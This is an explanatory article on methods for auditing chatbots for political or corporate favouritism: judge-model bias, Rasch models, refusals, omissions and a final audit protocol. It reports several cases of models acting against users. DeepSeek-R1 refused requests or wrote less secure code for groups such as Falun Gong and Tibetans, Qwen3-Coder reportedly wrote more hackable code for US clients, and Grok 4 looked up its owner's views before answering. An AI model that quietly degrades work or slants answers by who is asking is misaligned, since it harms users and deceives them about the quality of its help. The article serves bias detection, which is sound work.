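Comparing two answers from the same model controls for its general helpfulness, but the score does not show which side got the better answer. Suppose two models each treat 80 of 100 pairs evenly. In the other 20, one model always answers the left-wing request better, while the other favours each side ten times. Both score 80%, although only the first has a consistent political bias. Publishing the direction of each uneven pair would allow a matched-pairs test, which would easily distinguish a 20 to 0 split from a 10 to 10 split.

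The ranking also depends on the setup. Anthropic ran its own models with a system prompt that asks for even-handedness, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers and agreed with GPT-5's grades on 92% of individual pairs, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts in which the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, which had the lowest score. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

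Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 showed less political bias than any earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI scored open-ended answers on several kinds of bias, which is closer to everyday use than a rating scale. But a lower score could mean that a model expresses fewer opinions overall rather than that it treats two parties more equally. The evaluation also left out web search, so it could not have detected a model looking up its owner's views before answering, as Grok 4 did.

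## Free-text answers: scoring, refusals and omissions

Most people ask chatbots for explanations and advice, not ratings from 1 to 5. DIF tests need scores, so an auditor who collects free-text answers must first convert them to numbers, usually by having another language model, called a judge model, score them. This conversion can make the tested model appear to show favouritism when it does not, or hide favouritism that it does show.

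### When the judge is biased

Suppose a chatbot treats companies X and Y identically, but the judge gives every answer about X an extra 0.3 points. In Design B, the auditor would report that the chatbot favours X by 0.3 points, because the judge's bias affects the scores in the same way as a bias in the chatbot would.

A double difference removes this error if the same judge scores every model's answers, because all the answers about X get the extra 0.3 points. It also removes a judge's general preference for the writing of its own developer's models, which raises their scores for X and Y equally. It does not remove a bias toward particular combinations, such as when a Claude judge scores Claude's answers too high only if they concern Anthropic. Finke and Casper found no significant bias among judges toward their own developers, but an auditor with one model and one judge cannot check for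 this.

Measuring a judge's bias directly requires an independent standard. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings. Nine models answered 596 prompts, three trained annotators rated each answer, and the same nine models then acted as judges. The main terms of the regression were

judge's score = judge's leniency + slope × human score + self-bias + family bias + error.

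Self-bias is the extra score a judge gives its own answers, and family bias is the extra score it gives other models from the same family. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than expected from the human ratings, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their families. The effects were around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but most models' average scores were between 0.90 and 1, so a bias of that size could change their ranking.

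The same regression can measure a judge's bias toward company X if a term for answers about X replaces the self-bias term. If people rate the answers about X one point higher and the judge's slope is 0.5, an unbiased judge will rate them only half a point higher. An analyst who left out the slope would wrongly conclude that the judge is biased against X.

This method treats the human ratings as correct. If the annotators dislike X, a neutral judge will appear to favour it. Random errors in the human ratings also make the slope too shallow, and real differences in quality can then look like bias.

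### Many-facet Rasch models

Psychometricians have long had a model for examiners who mark essays more or less strictly. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, extends the Rasch model with a term for the rater. For an audit, it would be

log-odds of a rating of k instead of k − 1 = θ − δ − α − τ_k.

Here θ is how favourable the answer is, δ is how hard it is to score highly on the quality being rated, α is the judge's severity, and τ_k is the threshold for the step up to k. Suppose θ is 1, δ is 0 and τ_4 is 0.5. For a lenient judge with an α of −0.5, the log-odds are 1, so the judge is 2.7 times as likely to give a 4 as a 3. For a strict judge with an α of 0.5, the log-odds are 0, so the two scores are equally likely.

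The basic model assumes that a judge is equally severe with every answer. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls this assumption potentially unrealistic when raters have biases. If a judge's severity depends on which entity the answer is about, the judge shows differential rater functioning, the counterpart of DIF for raters. To test for it, the analyst subtracts another term, β, for each combination of judge and entity. If β is −0.4 for answers about X, the judge's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring ratings are about 1.5 times what its usual severity predicts.

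*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) tested nine language models this way. The models rated up to 5,990 social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness, and the analysis included a β for each pairing of a model with one of the 14 groups that the comments targeted. Of these 126 terms, 82 were significant, whereas chance would produce about 13 even at the 10% level. All nine models found hatefulness in comments about Muslims more readily than their own overall severity predicted, and they generally found it less readily in comments about gay people.

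Sachdeva and Boudol fixed each comment's hatefulness at the value estimated from human ratings. Without such an outside standard, the analysis cannot detect a bias that all the judges share. If every judge favours X by the same amount, the analysis will count that bias as part of how favourable the answers about X are.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one many-facet model to human raters of summaries and another to language-model raters. Fitting the two groups separately lets people and machines use the rating scale differently, but their severities then have no common zero point. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a graded response model to check whether a judge is consistent with itself. Its items are versions of the judge's prompt, including versions with a typo, a changed line break or a paraphrase. An auditor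 could add a version that changes only the company's name and test it for DIF.

### Names and labels

A judge can respond to a label alone. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then rate all the sets from 1 to 7. The sets contained no writing by the models, so no judge could recognise its own style. Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher scores, but this was mostly because some models chose better sets. The researchers excluded two judges that gave over four-fifths of their ratings to two neighbouring scores. For the remaining eight, they estimated an average self-preference of 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of the sets and the judges' severity. Self-preference varied considerably between judges, so the near-zero average does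 not show that each one was unbiased.

The researchers then told the judges that a set was either their "own selection" or the work of "another language model". All ten judges gave higher scores when the set was labeled as their own, with an average of about 4.9 compared with 4.5, regardless of who had made it. An answer that includes "As Claude, I was made by Anthropic" could affect a Claude judge in the same way.

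Company and country labels also affect how models judge text. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of which model had written the text. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed less with statements attributed to "a person from China" than with statements attributed to "a person". DeepSeek's reasoning model showed this bias on a statement about Taiwan's sovereignty, so an auditor cannot assume that a Chinese model used as a judge will favour China.

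Label effects can also cancel out in the average. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three current models to score four of his texts from 0 to 10. He changed only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Claude" to "Document_from_Gemini", and collected 152 scores for each combination of judge, text and filename. The table shows how much higher each judge scored a text when the filename credited the judge's own model family instead of a rival.

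| Text | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | +0.03 | −0.09 | +0.07 |
| Book extract | −0.14 | −0.56 | +0.04 |
| Article on chess | −0.02 | −0.49 | +0.03 |
| Exam answer | −0.01 | +0.75 | +0.05 |
| Average | −0.04 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

Adding its own name hardly changes Sonnet's scores on average, but it lowers the score for the book extract by half a point and raises the score for the exam answer by three quarters of a point. The published 95% interval for the average effect is −0.14 to −0.06. Treating the four texts as a sample gives an interval from about −1.1 to +0.9, so these data are weak evidence of how Sonnet would treat other texts. The effect also depends on how the judge receives the text. In an exploratory test on the exam answer, adding Claude's name raised the score Sonnet gave by 0.69 through one service, made no difference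 when Popov used another set-up, and lowered the score by 0.28 when the judge opened an uploaded file.

The best remedy is to hide the names. The auditor can replace "Anthropic" with "the company" and delete anything that reveals which model wrote the answer. This is difficult because a description of a well-known scandal still identifies the company.

### Judges that agree with each other

High agreement with people or other judges does not make a judge interchangeable with them. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 essays in the format of Brazil's university entrance exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Each judge's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.47 to 0.56, but the judges differed in severity by up to 219 points. If one judge scored the answers about X and another scored those about Y, the difference in severity would look like favouritism.

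Updating a judge can cause the same error. Replacing one model version with another shifted severity by up to 133 points. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays would have detected four of the five shifts that Sunkavalli studied. Averaging several scores from one judge made them more stable but no more accurate. Calibrating each judge on 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed most of the error that calibration could remove.

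Several judges may also share a bias. Contreras used three judges from different developers, and none rated its own developer's models. Their ratings of how much a model pads its answers correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. If a chatbot writes longer answers about X, a panel of judges could agree that those answers are more padded when human readers would barely notice a difference.

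### Refusals

A model asked for its opinion may not give one. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) gave models 105 statements on American social and economic policy and let them respond freely. They tested GPT-3.5, a small Llama model, and versions of each that they had trained to take liberal or conservative positions. Another model, Mistral-Small, either rated each response on a four-step scale of agreement or marked it as avoiding the question. The table shows the share of responses that avoided the question.

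| Model | Original | Trained to be liberal | Trained to be conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 92.55% | 0.42% | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.02% | 3.54% | 12.56% |

The analysis had two stages. The first fitted a 2PL model to avoidance, in which θ is the run's tendency to avoid questions. The second fitted a generalised partial credit model to only the remaining responses, with a separate θ for how far they leaned left or right. This model predicts the choice between each pair of neighbouring steps on the scale, such as "agree" and "strongly agree".

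Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary models mostly avoid ideological questions and are less biased than earlier studies suggested. The evidence that they avoid these questions is much stronger. ChatGPT took a position on only about 8 of the 105 statements per run. If it answered only the least controversial ones, its answers could look balanced even if its answers to the rest would have been biased.

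The effective sample is also small. The researchers ran each of the six models 105 times, which gave 630 runs and satisfied a rule of thumb of five respondents per item, but runs of the same model resemble each other. If every statement had the avoidance rates in the table, about 60% of the variation in avoidance would be between models, and the 630 runs would carry about as much information as 10 independent ones. Four of the six models were also specially trained to take sides, so an item's discrimination may mostly reflect that training. The researchers call the work a pilot study.

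Keeping refusals as a separate outcome is still the right approach for an audit. In this invented example, a chatbot receives 100 requests to assess an allegation against each of two companies:

| | Refusals | Critical answers | Favourable answers | Favourable share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company Y | 0 | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Company X | 50 | 30 | 20 | 40% |

An auditor who drops the refusals will find no difference between X and Y, even though people who ask about Y read criticism 60 times in 100 and people who ask about X read it 30 times. The refusals also leave the chatbot's leaning uncertain. X's share of favourable answers would be 70% if the chatbot had answered all 50 refused requests favourably, and 20% if it had answered them all critically. Reporting this range is more honest than assuming that the refused requests resemble the others.

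The auditor can run an ordinary DIF test on refusals, matching runs by their refusal rate on the anchor questions. A second test can then compare the answers. The second test needs more runs when refusals are frequent. At ChatGPT's avoidance rate, the auditor would need about 4,660 runs per company to collect 347 usable answers.

Whether a refusal helps an entity depends on the request. Refusing to write a flyer for a protest against a government protects that government, but refusing to write software for an organisation denies it a service. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reports in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. An audit should therefore include requests for praise, criticism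 and ordinary help. Comparing refusals of praise and criticism distinguishes a model that is cautious about X, and refuses both, from one that protects X by refusing only criticism.

A refusal may come from the service hosting a model rather than from the model. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek's online service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable model to exclude such filters. It still saw the model refuse after planning an answer in its reasoning. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers on sensitive Chinese topics differed from other models' answers, but that the version hosted by Amazon showed no such difference. These studies used different tasks, so their results can all be right. An auditor has to state which version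 of a model they tested and through which service.

### Omission and emphasis

A model can favour a company in polite, accurate prose by leaving out the worst facts. Completeness makes up a third of Finke and Casper's favourability score, so losing one point for omissions lowers an answer's overall score by only a third of a point.

Even a separate completeness score can miss selective omission. In an invented example, a chatbot summarises the same five-fact story 100 times for each company, and the auditor counts how many summaries mention each fact.

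| Fact | Summaries about Y | Summaries about X |
|---|---|---|
| The product had a defect | 95 | 95 |
| The company knew for two years | 80 | 50 |
| A regulator fined the company | 75 | 70 |
| The company recalled the product | 70 | 85 |
| The company apologised | 40 | 60 |

Summaries mention 3.6 of the five facts on average for both companies, so a judge who scored completeness by counting facts would see no difference. But the summaries about X contain fewer damaging facts (2.15 against 2.5) and more mitigating ones (1.45 against 1.1). Each fact can serve as an item, scored as mentioned or omitted, and the odds of mentioning that the company knew are a quarter as high for X as for the other company.

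The auditor should write the list of facts before reading any answers, and use the same story for both companies with only the name changed. If the stories differ, a gap may just reflect that one company's real scandal had more damaging details. The auditor should measure emphasis separately, for example by checking whether the first paragraph contains a damaging fact and what share of the words concerns the company's defence.

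A fact list works only when the auditor supplies the story. For open questions, the auditor can compare the answer with the model's reasoning trace. If the trace mentions a fine and the answer doesn't, the model had the fact but left it out. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* searched DeepSeek-R1's responses to 646 prompts on politically sensitive topics for omissions as well as refusals. Its baseline was 20 prompts on harmless topics that did not mention China. For an audit of favouritism, the same sensitive topics with another country's name would be a better baseline, because they would separate caution about China from caution about the topic.

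A test can also use other models' answers as the standard. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* measured how far each model's answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics deviated from the others'. DeepSeek-R1 deviated most in all ten categories. No model stood out on 100 questions about sensitive American topics, which suggests that DeepSeek-R1 differs on China specifically and not on politics in general. But a deviation score doesn't show whether an answer omitted something, added something or took a different view. The comparison models were also mostly Western, and the researchers acknowledge that Eastern ones might have given a different result.

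### Several claims in one answer

Claims taken from the same answer share a prompt, a line of argument and often a conclusion, so scoring them separately violates the assumption of local independence. If an auditor extracts ten claims from each of 200 answers, and the correlation between claims in the same answer is 0.3, the 2,000 claims carry as much information as about 540 independent ones.

If a short summary has room for only three facts, a chatbot that mentions the apology also has to leave something else out, so a flag on one fact may be a side effect of a flag on another. The total number of damaging facts per answer is therefore a safer main outcome, and single facts can be tested as a follow-up.

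Pooling claims also gives long answers too much weight. Suppose half of the answers about X are critical and make 5 claims each, and the other half are favourable and make 15 each. Then 75% of the claims are favourable, although only 50% of the answers are. Averaging within each answer first fixes this and most of the dependence between claims.

Scoring one answer on several qualities doesn't create separate items either. Judges tend to let an overall impression influence every score, which psychometricians call a halo effect. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that language models do this more than trained people. Asking the judge about each quality in a separate call halved the effect.

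### Forced choices and open answers

An auditor could avoid most of these problems by requiring a one-word verdict, but that verdict may differ from what the model tells people who ask an ordinary question. According to Wachter and colleagues, a 2024 study by Röttger and others found that models gave substantively different answers to a political questionnaire when they had to choose an option than when they could write freely.

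Results can also differ between structured formats. Contreras measured the same tendencies in 25 models with direct statements and with short scenarios that offered four options. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

A forced-choice test should include an explicit option not to answer. A neutral option in the middle of the scale doesn't replace it, because a model may select the neutral option whether its answer is moderate or it is declining to answer. Auditors can also ask a sample of their questions in both forced-choice and free-text formats. If X does better than Y in the forced-choice answers but not in the free-text ones, the favouritism is specific to the format, and the free-text answers are the better guide to what users see.

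### Outcomes a machine can check

Some tasks can be scored without judging tone. If a chatbot writes software for a named client, a program can test whether the code works and scan it for known security flaws, and this scoring adds no bias for or against the client. A program can also count how often a model cites a particular paper or recommends a particular supplier.

CrowdStrike's study shows how such an experiment works, although it used a judge model. DeepSeek-R1 did each of 50 coding tasks five times under each of 121 descriptions of the client, such as "a financial institution based in Tibet", that had no bearing on the task. The model wrote seriously insecure code in 19% of cases when it was given no description, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an odds ratio of 1.59, just above the ETS boundary for negligible DIF.

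That single comparison is weak evidence. Each description produced 250 answers. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, the p-value is about 0.03 before correcting for the 120 descriptions compared with that baseline. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong in general. Those results are more convincing because the names appeared in many descriptions.

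The judge is a further weakness. It agreed with a human about whether code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 answers, but 85 is less than one answer per description, too few to show whether the judge was harsher on code for Tibet. The code may have revealed the client to the judge, for example in a comment or the name of an application. Running a security scanner on the same files would settle whether the judge was harsher, but only for flaws that the scanner can find.

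CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's values may have given the names negative associations, which affected unrelated work.

*Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reported a similar result in October 2026 for another Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. According to Arghire, the model wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one, and its code for a US defence contractor was 19% more likely to be hackable. If this is a relative increase from, say, 20% to 23.8%, an auditor would need about 1,860 independent answers per client to detect it with 80% power. Any model might write different code for a defence contractor, and running the same tasks on other developers' models would show whether the gap is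 specific to Alibaba.

### A workable protocol

An auditor who suspects that a chatbot favours company X could combine these remedies as follows.

1. Choose 19 ordinary companies of similar size and fame to serve as placebos. Write 60 prompts, put all 20 names into each, and run every version twice. This gives 2,400 answers per model. Include requests for praise, criticism and practical help, and add anchor prompts that name no company. Send everything to the suspected model and to models from at least three other developers.
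2. Before collecting answers, define the outcomes. These should include refusal, tone, the number of damaging facts and the number of mitigating facts. Add a task with a machine-checked result if X could plausibly be a client.
3. Remove company names and signs of authorship from the answers before scoring. Ask a separate model to guess the company in each one. If it does better than chance, the blinding has partly failed.
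4. Have at least two judges from different developers score every answer, with a separate call for each quality. Keep the same versions throughout, and rescore a fixed set of answers regularly to detect changes.
5. Test the judges for bias by giving them 100 answers twice, once with X's name and once with another company's. If the effect of the swap varies between answers with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, this measures the average bias to within about 0.08 points. Check whether the effect differs between critical and favourable answers, since opposite biases can cancel.
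6. Have people score a random sample of answers about X and about the other companies, also without names. If judges and people typically differ by 0.8 points, 100 answers in each group measure the judges' bias only to within 0.22 points, which is more than the 0.14 points of favouritism that Finke and Casper estimated for OpenAI. Reaching 0.1 points takes about 490 answers in each group.
7. Analyse refusals first and the remaining answers second, and report both. Average the results within each prompt, then calculate the double difference between the suspected model and the others.
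8. Repeat the whole analysis with each placebo company in X's place. If the chatbot treats X like any other company, X will have the largest of the 20 effects only one time in 20.
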